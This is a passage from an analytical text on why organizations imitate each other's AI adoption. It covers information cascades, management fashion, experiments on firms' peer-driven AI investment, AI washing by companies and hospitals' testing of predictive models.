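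The first two hospitals could also both reject the model, which happens with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 / 2) = 0.595 and starts a correct cascade. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree. Their evidence then cancels out, and the third hospital starts afresh as if it were the first. Adding up all these fresh starts gives

wrong cascade eventually = 0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

A cascade toward either adoption or rejection is almost certain to start early. The chance that ten hospitals choose without starting one is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. By the same arithmetic, there is also a 24.7% chance that a cascade will lead every later hospital to reject a good model.

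More accurate pilots reduce the risk of a wrong cascade, but less than one might hope. The probability that one eventually forms is 0.37 when pilots are right 60% of the time, 0.14 when they are right 80% of the time, and 0.06 at 90%.

Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and illustrated it with a choice between two restaurants. Of 100 diners, 99 have private evidence that restaurant B is better, but general opinion slightly favors A. The one diner whose evidence favors A happens to choose first. The second diner's evidence cancels the first diner's, which leaves only general opinion, so the second diner also goes to A. Everyone else does the same, although the group's combined evidence overwhelmingly favors B.

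### What a thousand adopters prove

In the worked case, an outsider who sees a thousand hospitals using the triage model should put the chance that it is worth buying at about 75%. One favorable pilot would have given 70%, and two independent ones 84%. The thousand purchases are weaker evidence than two independent pilots because nearly all of the hospitals were following the first few. If ten hospitals had pooled their pilots and gone with the majority, they would have made the right choice about 90% of the time.

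Each hospital that copies is still behaving sensibly, because it is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if it relied on its own pilot. But later choosers are worse off because they never see its evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review three decades of research on such models in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and conclude that cascades can block learning completely.

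This discourages the on-site testing that fit depends on. Once a cascade is under way, a pilot that is right 70% of the time can't change the decision, so a hospital has no reason to pay for one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch expected that people who had to buy their information would do so only until a cascade started. A hospital can still sensibly depart from what others chose if its test is accurate enough, which in this example means right more than about 75% of the time. A three-month silent trial on the hospital's own patients might well be that accurate.

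If the first chooser's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second will defer to it and a cascade begins at once. Later choosers would be better off if the first chooser's evidence were slightly worse than theirs, because the second would then use its own. A famous teaching hospital with somewhat better analysts could therefore lead a whole region to copy its decision on the basis of one trial.

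Cascades are easy to break, unlike most other kinds of conformity. The thousand purchases contain so little information that one public result can offset them. If a public body released a single unfavorable trial, no more accurate than one hospital's pilot, the chance that the triage model is worth buying would fall from 75% to 57%. The next hospital would then go by its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private evidence is right 75% of the time, the thousandth chooser is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there are no public results, 0.86 with an average of one per thousand choosers, and 0.98 with an average of ten. Independent evaluators of AI tools may therefore be much more useful than their number suggests, if buyers are copying to learn.

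Cascades can also reverse when nothing has changed. In another of their examples, the choosers know there is a 5% chance that the right choice will change at some point, but the probability that their behavior reverses is more than 9%. They were never very confident in the original cascade, so a few chance signals are enough to reverse it. Vendors constantly update AI tools, so on this theory buyers should switch between enthusiasm and rejection more often than the tools' real value changes.

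The historical examples are only suggestive. For decades doctors removed millions of children's tonsils more or less routinely, though no controlled studies had supported the practice as it spread. In most cases the operation was unnecessary, according to a critic whom Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, and some children died. In England in 1938, some regions performed it at half the national rate and others at three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was differences in medical opinion. A cascade among doctors would produce this pattern, but so would normative pressure if doctors in each region had trained under the same teachers.

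The spread of hybrid corn in a New Mexico village shows how a cascade might start from a good result on the wrong measure. The new seed yielded three times as much as the old. The share of the village's 84 growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. Early adopters could see the yield straight away, but the taste became clear only with use. Hospitals could likewise see how fast a triage model is before they discover that it misses heart attacks.

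Several of the model's assumptions fit AI purchases badly. Real hospitals talk to each other and publish results, which should make cascades rarer. They can also start small by piloting a tool in one ward, and later theoretical work found that behavior generally converges on the right answer when choices can vary by degree. Other assumptions are too optimistic. In the model, pilots are independent, but ten hospitals that have all watched the same vendor's demonstration have roughly one piece of evidence among them. Every hospital in the model also gains equally from the tool. If needs differ and buyers don't know each other's, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to start later and less often, but those that do start can lead organizations to adopt a tool that is a poor choice for them.

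### Consultants, vendors and the press

Cascades start without anyone intending them, but in markets for management ideas, many people's job is to get others to adopt. *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), by the management scholar Eric Abrahamson, includes these promoters in a theory of how innovations spread. In this theory, organizations that are sure of their goals and of what works choose efficiently, unless a powerful outsider such as a government forces a choice on them. Organizations that are unsure imitate others. Abrahamson called imitation within a group of similar organizations a "fad", and imitation of models from outside the group, such as those from consulting firms or the business press, a "fashion". He argued that useless techniques can spread and useful ones can disappear. Earlier researchers had mostly studied efficient choice, and so assumed that whatever had spread must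 be useful.

*Management Fashion* (1996) examined the supply side in more detail. Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that a technique is at the leading edge of rational management. Consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press compete to spot what managers are beginning to want, put it into persuasive language and spread it. Managers want such techniques because others expect them to use means that are both efficient and new. A head nurse who has run the same triage system well for ten years may look efficient but out of date.

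Consultants make organizations more alike partly because there are so few large consulting firms. DiMaggio and Powell argued that these firms spread a small number of organizational models around the country. By Harrison's account, consultants' advice to WNET, a public television station, was partly about making a sleepy nonprofit seem modern. When a dozen hospitals take advice from the same firm, they may appear to have decided independently when they are all relying on that firm's judgment.

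Vendors and the press affect which choices other organizations see. A vendor's website lists its customers but not the hospitals that tried the product and returned it, and a newspaper is more likely to report a launch than a quiet cancellation. The cascade model assumes that everyone sees rejections as well as purchases. A board that sees only purchases doesn't know whether five out of six hospitals bought the tool or five out of sixty, and it will give those purchases far too much weight if it forgets this.

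Career concerns also lead managers to copy each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a manager copies an earlier one to protect a reputation for ability. A chief information officer whose purchase fails looks less foolish if everyone else bought the same thing. Copying is safe for this manager even when the evidence is poor, so publishing better evidence may not change much.

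One weakness of management fashion theory as an account of AI is that it describes beliefs that rise and fall, whereas many people have become more interested in AI for good reason, because it has improved so much in recent years. Those who promote a fashion can also be right. The theory is more convincing about particular forms of adoption than about the technology as a whole. For example, it helps explain the sudden conviction that every company needs an AI strategy or a chief AI officer. It also explains what managers talk about better than what their staff use.

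### Mindful and mindless innovation

An organization can copy others and still think about what it is copying. This is the central point of E. Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller's *Innovating Mindfully with Information Technology* (2004). A firm innovates mindfully when it reasons about a new technology from the facts of its own organization. It innovates mindlessly when its actions show no such attention, as when it buys a system because everyone else is buying one. Swanson and Ramiller were writing about information technology in general, and had in mind how large companies follow one another in adopting one kind of business software after another.

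The distinction is independent of the four reasons for copying, because an organization can attend to local facts at any stage, from the first decision to the daily use of the system. A hospital that bought the triage model because a rival had one could still act mindfully if it then examined its own records, found that most of the delay comes after triage, and limited the software to the night shift, when it is short of nurses. By contrast, a hospital that started from a measured delay could install the vendor's standard version and never review it.

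Swanson and Ramiller also treated the two kinds of firm as dependent on each other. Bandwagon buyers enlarge the market for a technology, which can bring better support and more trained staff for everyone, including careful adopters. Stories of the careful adopters' successes then encourage others to buy without much thought. This suggests that mindless copying may benefit an industry as a whole, though it does less for the patients of a hospital that copied badly.

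Their work is an essay that doesn't test its claims, and "mindless" adoption is hard to measure fairly. A researcher who knows that a project failed will find it easy to read inattention into its early stages. To avoid this, someone would have to score the adopter's reasoning from documents written before the outcome was known, checking, for instance, whether they mention the organization's own patients, records and staffing or only the market and the competition. The four conditions of fit would cover much of what to check for.

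### One measure, several pressures

The main objection to this body of work concerns its evidence. In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined how researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's article, focusing on 26 studies that had tried to measure at least one of the three pressures. They found that a measure meant for one pressure could usually have measured another just as well. They also found that researchers invoked mimetic pressure disproportionately often, given that it was one of three in the original article.

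Studies often find that an organization becomes more likely to adopt something as more of its peers do. This may be mimetic pressure, but the peers may all answer to the same regulator (coercive pressure) or employ managers from the same schools (normative pressure). They could also be learning from each other or protecting their market share. The number of earlier adopters rises in every case, so researchers can't identify the cause from that number alone.

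Scott describes a well-known and careful study by Tolbert and Zucker of how American cities adopted civil service reforms between 1880 and 1935. A city's own characteristics predicted whether it adopted early, which suggests that early adopters were acting in their own interest. Among late adopters, they no longer predicted adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that these cities were conforming to what had become the legitimate way to run a city. The result is evidence that late adopters weren't choosing on the basis of their own needs, but it doesn't show why. An information cascade would produce the same pattern, since choosers in a cascade ignore their own circumstances, and so would a general rule from above.

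Mizruchi and Fein linked researchers' preference for mimetic explanations to the habits of North American organization theory, which paid more attention to how managers think than to the power some organizations have over others. If they were right, the literature overstates how often organizations copy out of uncertainty and understates how often they are forced to. This matters for AI because the two causes call for different remedies. For example, an agency that bought a tool because its funder required it will not drop it after reading a critical evaluation.

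Powell has since said that if he were reviewing the article today, he would object that coercive pressure sounds much like an older theory, resource dependence, in which organizations comply with whoever controls the resources they need. He would also ask what happens when the pressures conflict. This may well happen with AI. For example, a hospital's investors could push for a triage model while its nurses' professional body opposes it.

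If the aim is to explain why hospitals resemble each other, a defender can fairly reply that organizations rarely have a single motive, as the WNET case suggests, and that insisting on one is pedantic. The reply is weaker if the aim is to foresee failures, because the pressures leave different evidence. Anyone can look up the date and text of a grant condition before the purchase, but a board's wish to seem modern may leave no record.

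### Telling the reasons apart

Each of the four reasons makes different organizations worth copying, and how much bad news about the tool reduces copying should also depend on the reason. A study can use these differences to tell the reasons apart.

| Reason for copying | Whose adoption should matter | Likely response to a credible bad test |
|---|---|---|
| Looking legitimate | Prominent organizations, including ones in other markets | Little, until the people the adopter wants to impress hear of it |
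| Keeping up with a rival | Direct competitors only | Depends on whether customers still prefer the rival |
| Learning | Organizations likely to have tested the tool | Large, even after many have adopted |
| Obeying | Nobody's; the rule or the funder matters | None until the rule changes |

Researchers with only adoption dates cannot use most of this. At a minimum, they need to know what evidence the adopter had before it learned of others' choices. An organization that copies to learn overrides its own evidence, whereas one whose own pilot went well would have bought anyway. Researchers also need to know which other organizations the adopter was watching. If a hospital follows competitors in its own city but ignores equally famous hospitals elsewhere, rivalry is a more likely motive than a wish to look legitimate.

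Common causes, such as the release of a better model, are harder to deal with, because researchers can statistically control only for the causes they know about. The cleanest solution is to randomly assign what each organization hears. Some hospitals might learn that a nearby competitor has adopted a tool, and others that a similar hospital in a distant city has. A third group might receive the results of the distant hospital's trial, and a fourth might hear nothing. If only the news about the competitor changes hospitals' plans, rivalry is the likely reason. If news of the distant hospital's adoption changes plans as much as news of the competitor's, and the trial results change them even more, the hospitals are probably learning.

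Such an experiment would still need to follow the hospitals after they buy, since a board that wants to look legitimate will report the same intention to adopt as one that wants shorter waits. The two should differ later in whether anybody keeps checking the scores. Studying obedience requires a different design, since researchers can rarely assign regulations at random. The natural approach is to compare organizations that a new rule barely covers with those it barely misses, such as hospitals slightly above and below the size at which a grant condition applies, and see whether the groups diverge when the rule takes effect.

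## Experiments on whether firms copy each other's AI investment

Two rival hospitals that buy the same triage model in the same spring may be copying each other, or the vendor may have cut its price for both. As Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Innovation Race*, when competitors' choices move together, it is hard to tell whether one firm influenced the other or both responded to the same event. Researchers have therefore looked for events that changed some firms' incentives but not their rivals', such as changes in state tax credits for research. Such events are rare, and a skeptic can usually suggest some way they affected the rivals too.

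Since 2024, economists have tested more directly whether firms copy each other's AI investment. They tell randomly chosen firms how many of their peers actually use AI, then check whether those firms' plans change.

### How the experiments work

The method relies on most executives not knowing how many of their peers have adopted AI. In a large survey, researchers ask each executive to guess what share of similar firms have adopted it. They then tell a random half the actual share, taken from an earlier round of the survey. All the executives then say what share of their peers they expect to invest in AI in the near future and what their own firm plans to do.

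Because the half that hears the figure is chosen at random, both halves face the same software prices, grants and product launches on average. If the informed half plans to invest more, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the news about peers caused it.

This gives the effect of hearing a figure. To get the effect of expecting more peers to invest, researchers divide one change by the other:

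effect of expectations = change in own plans / change in expected investment by peers

Suppose two firms both underestimate their peers' AI investment by 10 points. One is told the true figure and raises its estimate by 8 points. If it then plans to invest 6 points more than the other firm, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75 points for each point of expected peer investment. The actual calculation averages over firms with errors of every size. It gives the most weight to firms that were furthest wrong, because their expectations change most, so the result may not apply to a firm that knew its market well.

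### Twelve European countries

The largest test of AI investment is *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added questions to a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission in late 2025, and analyzed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. They told some firms what share of firms of their size and sector had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy.

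On average, firms underestimated how common AI investment was by 14 percentage points in their own country and by 7 points in Germany, France and Italy. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, put the domestic shortfall at about 18 points and report that around 80% of firms guessed too low. Executives' guesses were also almost unrelated to how common AI investment was in their country. Firms in every country thought Germany, France and Italy were ahead of them, although six of the 12 countries were above the average for those three.

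These errors fit poorly with the popular picture of executives rushing into AI because everyone else seems to have it, since the typical executive thought that most similar firms had not invested. They also make an industry's adoption rate a doubtful measure of the pressure on a firm, because the firm may not know that rate.

Firms that received the news, a short message in the survey, expected 27.9% of their domestic peers to invest in AI over the next year, compared with 23.6% in the control group. They also planned to put 10.13% of their own investment into AI, compared with 8.33% in the control group, so the message raised the planned share by about a fifth.

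Domestic peers account for the response. Each additional point in the expected share of domestic peers investing raised a firm's own planned AI share by 0.57 points. The estimate for Germany, France and Italy was −0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since the news raised expectations by 4.3 points for domestic peers and 3.3 points for foreign ones, the two estimates together imply

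0.570 × 4.3 − 0.224 × 3.3 ≈ 1.7 points

which is close to the 1.8 points by which plans actually rose. If the true foreign effect is exactly zero, the domestic one is probably nearer 1.8/4.3, or about 0.4. The finding that domestic peers matter is therefore firmer than the figure of 0.57.

That figure is also easy to misread because it relates the share of peers that invest anything in AI to the share of its budget that a firm plans to spend on AI. If a firm raised its estimate of how many peers invest from 20% to 30%, it would move another 5.7% of its investment into AI. This would be a big change for most firms, which planned to spend 10% or less of their budget.

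Baumann and colleagues found no clear effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all. The estimate was positive but imprecise, partly because 78% of the control group already planned to invest. The experiment is therefore more informative about how much firms spend than about whether they start investing.

Executives who have just heard that competitors are ahead might also give a higher number to avoid seeming backward. The foreign result is some evidence against this, because the message also gave a foreign figure, and respondents who only wanted to sound up to date should have reacted to both.

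### Robots but not AI in Italy

Cullen and colleagues (revised February 2026), whose team overlaps with Baumann's, ran a similar experiment in the Bank of Italy's 2025 business survey and got a different result for AI. They analyzed about 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees. On average, these firms underestimated their competitors' use of AI or robots by 24.6 percentage points. Learning the actual figure raised the share of competitors they expected to use such technology by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

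Among informed firms, 44.3% planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the control group. The share planning to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, was 2.1 points higher among informed firms, a statistically insignificant difference, and the share planning to use generative AI was 0.2 points lower. For each additional percentage point of competitors that a firm expected to adopt a technology, its own chance of adopting it rose by 0.704 points for robots, 0.020 for predictive AI and 0.066 for generative AI.

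The AI estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. Their standard errors are about 0.24, so the 95% intervals extend to roughly 0.5 for both kinds of AI. An effect more than half the size of the one for robots would fit the data. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out modest effects, but they think the response was clearly weaker for AI than for robots.

The researchers suggest two reasons why learning of competitors' adoption had a weaker effect on plans to use AI than on plans to use robots. About half of the control group already planned to use each kind of AI, compared with 38% for robots, which left less room for an increase. Robots are also an established technology that firms tend to use extensively, while most firms using AI were still experimenting, so news of a competitor adopting AI was less alarming.

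The message may also have mattered, because firms received a single figure covering AI and robots together, and a manufacturer could easily have taken it to be mostly about robots. In addition, about 95% of respondents could go back and correct their first guess after reading the true figure, and some apparently did. Cullen and colleagues therefore had to estimate what each firm would have guessed without seeing it, which added noise to the calculation of the effect per point.

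The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Italian one measured whether a firm planned to use AI at all, and Baumann and colleagues didn't find a clear effect on that either. Where many firms already plan to use some AI, news about peers may mainly affect how much they spend. If so, copying would raise AI budgets more than the number of adopters, and surveys that count adopters would miss much of it.

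### Rivalry or learning

A firm may respond to its peers because it fears falling behind them or because it thinks they know something. Baumann and colleagues' model shows why the two are hard to tell apart. With foreign firms left out, a firm's best choice is

own investment = (1 − λ) × expected return + λ × expected investment by peers

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of strategic complementarity. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a firm expects a return of 10 and peer investment of 6, in the same arbitrary units. It invests 8. If it learns that its peers will invest 10, it raises its investment to 10 out of rivalry alone. If it also infers that AI is better than it thought and raises its expected return to 12, it invests 11, but an outsider sees only the total rise from 8 to 11.

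In this model, a firm that copies others is acting sensibly. A high λ can reflect a race for customers or real benefits from wide adoption, such as a larger supply of trained staff. Evidence of strategic complementarity therefore doesn't show that firms are adopting AI mindlessly.

If firms respond strongly to each other's adoption, it can spread well beyond the firms that start it. Suppose that a subsidy led 10 more firms in every hundred to use robots, and that all the others noticed and reacted as strongly as the Italian estimate of 0.704 implies. Another 7 would follow, then 5 more in response to those, and the total would eventually reach about 34, including the first 10. In reality the effect would be much smaller, because firms are bad at noticing what their competitors have adopted.

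Comparing markets is one way to separate learning from rivalry. A monopolist can learn from other firms but has no rivals to keep up with, so if rivalry drives the response, it should be stronger where domestic competition is stiffer. To test this, Baumann and colleagues split their sample in four ways. The table shows how much a firm's planned AI share changes when it expects one more percentage point of its domestic peers to invest. An asterisk marks groups in which the news changed beliefs too little to give a dependable estimate.

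| Firms compared | More exposed to domestic rivals | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller and larger turnover | 0.835* | 0.430 |
| Less and more concentrated markets | 0.803* | 0.418 |
| Non-tradable and tradable sectors | 0.680 | 0.465* |
| Lower and higher exports | 0.710* | 0.490 |

All four comparisons favor rivalry, but each relies on an undependable estimate.

The Italian results for robots point in the opposite direction, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The effect was 0.734 in more concentrated markets and 0.567 in less concentrated ones, and it was also larger among firms with high markups, which usually face less competition. Cullen and colleagues conclude only that learning must play some part, since firms responded even where competition was weak.

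An experiment with German firms provides evidence of both motives. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), the trial's public registration, describes a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would hear about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, another would hear how common AI was in its industry, and the third would hear nothing.

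Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, found that both messages raised firms' estimates of how much AI could improve productivity. When news about peers changes a firm's opinion of the technology, the firm is learning. But firms that already used AI cut their prices when they heard how many competitors used it, which looks like rivalry. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business, which is hard to explain by rivalry alone, since a competitor's head start should be bad news.

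None of these experiments is a good test of whether firms copy to look legitimate. Firms ignored news from Germany, France and Italy, which they believed to be ahead, but this is weak evidence against that motive because the foreign figure described ordinary firms of the same size and sector. A company that wants to look modern is more likely to imitate famous firms.

### Parents who would rather ban it

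Researchers have separated social pressure from learning more cleanly among individuals than among firms. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, studied parents deciding whether to pay for AI tools for their teenagers' education. The version in PNAS, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, covers about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents stated how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. They offered more when they believed more teenagers were using AI, and Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that social forces raised the amount by more than 60%.

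In follow-up experiments, news that other teenagers used AI had little effect on parents' opinion of AI's quality or on whether they wanted schools to ban it. If parents were learning from each other, the news should have improved their opinion. Another group of parents, who read about the possible harms of unstructured AI use, thought less of AI afterward and supported a school ban more, but were willing to pay as much as before.

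Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* describes "rat-race dynamics" among parents buying AI for their children. More than 70% of parents said AI would help their children in the short run, even though it might have negative long-term effects. It is reasonable for each parent to buy AI, but many would prefer that no parent could buy it.

It is not clear how far this carries over to firms. Schools rank children against each other, so one child's gain is partly another's loss, while an AI system that cuts a firm's costs is useful whatever its rivals do. A firm can also check its accounts a year later, but parents may not know for a decade whether their children learned less.

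The parents' experiment nevertheless included bad news about AI, which the firm experiments lacked. Researchers told firms how many peers had adopted AI or, in Germany, how much it had raised productivity, but they never told firms that AI had performed badly somewhere to see whether they would change their plans. If firms behaved like the parents, a hospital could read a damning evaluation of a triage model, believe it and buy the model anyway.

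Two NBER papers, by Baumann and colleagues and by Cullen and colleagues, suggest that governments could speed up adoption cheaply by publicizing how many firms have already invested. That would help if firms are holding back from something useful because they don't know how common it is. But a firm can learn very little from an adoption rate about whether the technology worked for those who bought it, and if firms are in a rat race, the publicity would speed it up.

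### Colleagues and coding agents

Within a company, colleagues seem to have more to do with who tries an AI tool than with who keeps using it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, analyzed Microsoft software engineers' usage logs from January to April 2026 for Copilot CLI, an agent that writes and runs code from the command line.

The strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried the agent was use by skip-level peers, the engineers who report up to the same manager's manager. When more than a quarter of them had used the agent in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than if none had. Someone who would otherwise have had a 5% chance of trying it that week would have about a 14% chance. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager had used it.

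Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as having kept the tool if they used it on at least five of their first 14 days. Use by peers and managers predicted this too, but less strongly. The odds were 66% higher if skip-level peers used the tool and 22% higher if a manager did. Engineers who before the rollout had been submitting two or more code changes a week had 31% higher odds of keeping it. Those who had already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to go back to.

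The Microsoft researchers measured coding activity rather than how well the agent fitted people's work. Coding activity may be a sign of fit, or it may just mean that busy coders had more occasions to use the agent, so the study doesn't settle whether people keep a tool because it fits their work. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher at Aalborg University, says roughly that they do, after first trying it because of their peers, in LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026). His own research found that compatibility with existing workflows was the only significant direct predictor of whether people intended to use generative AI tools.

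The study also wasn't an experiment. Similar engineers tend to work together and might have tried the agent at the same time without influencing each other. A manager who uses a tool may have told the team to use it. The psychologist Cat Hicks told LeadDev that some engineers adopt a tool because their colleagues make it feel safe to learn, and others because they fear looking foolish, but that usage figures look the same in the short term.

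In the Microsoft data, a tool that spread socially also seems to have been useful. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who started using it in the first week of the rollout merged about 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise. This is some evidence against the idea that imitative adoption usually goes badly, although the first week's adopters had the fewest colleagues to copy. The researchers, who work for the company that sells the tool, compared the gains by career stage and length of service, but did not compare engineers who followed their colleagues with those who started on their own. That comparison would have come close to testing whether imitation leads to worse fit.

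### Plans and what firms bought

Most of the evidence on firms concerns what executives said they would spend on AI, and they may spend the money elsewhere after seeing the price or having a bad quarter. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registration of the Italian trial, includes a plan to survey some of the firms again after a year, but the February 2026 paper has only the first year's answers. Menkhoff did follow firms over time, and found that AI adoption was more likely a year later where the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. That is better evidence than a stated plan, but the increase followed from changed beliefs about productivity, which both messages produced, so copying can't explain all of it.

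The surveys also define AI broadly. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the European survey counted any technology that makes a firm's work more efficient, whether by analyzing data, helping customers or automating routine steps. A firm that raised its AI budget from 8% to 10% might have bought software to rank job applicants, which would play a role in consequential decisions, or a tool for drafting invoices. The European and Italian samples also leave out banks and government agencies, which make many of the decisions about credit and benefits. Rivalry, the motive that the European results favor, should hardly affect a benefits agency because it has no competitors.

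None of the firm studies observed whether the AI that firms planned to buy suited them or was used in consequential decisions. Researchers could find out by going back to the same firms and asking what they had bought, what problem it was for, and whether anyone had tested it locally against an alternative. Chance decided which firms heard about their peers, so if the informed firms had more untested systems than the others, the reason would be the news about their peers rather than differences in how well the firms are run.

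## AI and safeguards adopted for appearance

The firms in the European and Italian experiments told researchers what they planned to do about AI. A firm can easily state a plan, or promise that someone will check the system, without following through. Sociologists have a theory of why organizations make such promises and leave their daily work unchanged.

### Why organizations separate form from work

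John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the theory in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that much of an organization's formal structure, such as its departments, job titles and written procedures, comes from society's ideas about what a proper organization should have. Funders, regulators and the public support organizations that have these things. But the approved forms may suit the work badly, and some contradict each other, so following them all would make an organization less effective. Since openly refusing them would lose it support, many organizations adopt the forms and let their staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

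Decoupling can last a long time because managers leave the work to professionals and trust them in good faith, and inspections become rare or ceremonial. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, which resembles AI adoption, a company employs economists whose analyses nobody reads or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they were prudent.

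A company can decouple its AI in this way, or it can decouple the safeguards around its AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) calls both "AI washing", a term modeled on greenwashing. It covers a firm that relabels an ordinary rules-based workflow as AI, as well as one that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. The second firm may be using a lot of AI without any controls. Elsayed is mainly concerned with the loss of trust that both practices cause, but they have opposite effects on the people subject to the firm's decisions.

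The hypothetical emergency department's triage model wrongly sends 100 patients a year to the slow queue. If the hospital has only announced the model, and nurses still sort patients as before, the model harms none of them. If the hospital uses the model and nurses' checks catch 60 of the errors, 40 patients a year still wait too long. If the checks exist only in the policy manual, all 100 patients wait too long, but the estimate in the hospital's risk assessment is still 40.

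### AI that exists mainly in announcements

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what US public firms said about AI with the AI staff they employed from 2016 to 2024. Li measured "AI talk" in quarterly earnings calls. For each year, Li used a word-association model to find the 100 terms closest in use to "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms, and Li kept only passages about current in-house projects that needed staff with AI skills. A firm's talk score is the weighted frequency of AI terms in the remaining passages. "AI walk" is the share of a firm's positions in résumé data whose descriptions include an AI term. Li excluded technology firms, firms with fewer than 100 employees and firms that never mentioned AI, which left 721.

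Firms that talked more about AI later employed more AI staff than firms that talked less, but large, established firms do more of both. When Li compared each firm with itself over time, its talk over the previous eight quarters did not predict its AI staffing. Talk predicted later staffing before 2019 but has done so far less since. In a later poster, also called *AI Washing*, Li counted 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a firm talked about AI and then hired nobody with AI skills for two years.

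Executives have a financial reason to talk about AI. According to the poster, when a firm's AI talk rose by one standard deviation, its shares gained about 0.2% over three days, but this reversed to a loss of 1.9% within a year. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI staff had no immediate effect but was followed by a gain of 9.3% over 12 months. The early gain from talk appears in both versions of the study. The later loss is less certain, because in the 2025 draft talk was still associated with higher returns a year later, and only firms that had talked without hiring had their shares marked down.

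After ChatGPT's release, chief executives whose wealth depends most on the share price also increased their AI talk much more than those whose wealth depends on it least, but the two groups' firms differed little in AI staffing. Firms talked more about AI in the week before selling new shares, and investors rewarded that talk roughly seven times as much as at other times. This is copying to look legitimate to investors.

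Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found much the same among about 2,300 Chinese listed firms. They scored rhetoric using the AI terms in company reports and a vision-language model's rating of exaggeration in investor slides, and action using patents, software and data assets, and research pay. A firm's rhetoric again did not predict its own later investment, and among firms short of finance, more rhetoric was followed by slightly less investment. Shares rose in the days around an announcement, but those of firms that talked a lot and invested little had lost ground after 180 days.

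Wen and Guo flagged 12.4% of their observations as AI washing, which sounds like a measure of how common it is. But they flagged a firm when its rhetoric was in the top 30% of its industry and its later investment was in the bottom half. If rhetoric and investment had nothing to do with each other, that rule would flag

0.30 × 0.50 = 15%

so the figure mostly reflects where they drew the lines. A more useful result is that the flagged firms had also promoted blockchain and the metaverse more than their industry did between 2017 and 2021, without building a business on either. A habit like that is visible before a firm's first AI announcement.

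Pressure from rivals seems to add to the exaggeration. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, measured the pressure on a US firm by its competitors' research spending relative to its own. Ju then ranked each firm among its peers on how much AI investment it disclosed and on how many AI-skilled employees it had, and took the difference. Pressure raised both disclosure and investment, but it raised disclosure more. Each standard deviation of pressure increased the gap by about 15% of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect remained when Ju used only the pressure that came from tax credits for research in rivals' states, which a firm's own habits could not have caused. If some of the planned spending in the survey experiments was also exaggerated, those experiments overstate the effect of peers on how much AI a firm buys.

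Exaggerated claims about AI can still cost investors money, but they do little harm in consequential decisions if the firm isn't using AI. These studies can't confirm that a firm isn't using it, because they measure in-house expertise, and a retailer needs none to buy software that ranks job applicants. A firm could boast of its own AI project, hire nobody for it, and still reject applicants based on a vendor's score.

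The studies by Li, Wen and Guo also left out the technology companies that sell AI. Exaggeration by these companies is more dangerous because customers act on it. A hospital that believes an inflated accuracy figure will use a weak model on real patients.

### Hospitals and the models they use

The best numbers on safeguards come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospitals' information technology. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare (*Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*), 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate which inpatients would get worse. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, that is, for working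 less well for some groups of patients.

About half of the other 56% of users had probably checked at least a few of their models for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a federal report on the same survey, separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. In 2023, 44% were in the first group for bias and 29% in the second. Nong's figure therefore seems to count only the first group, and about a quarter of users had tested none of their models for bias or couldn't say.

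In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested it for bias. These figures come from a survey sent to the person who knows most about each hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer.

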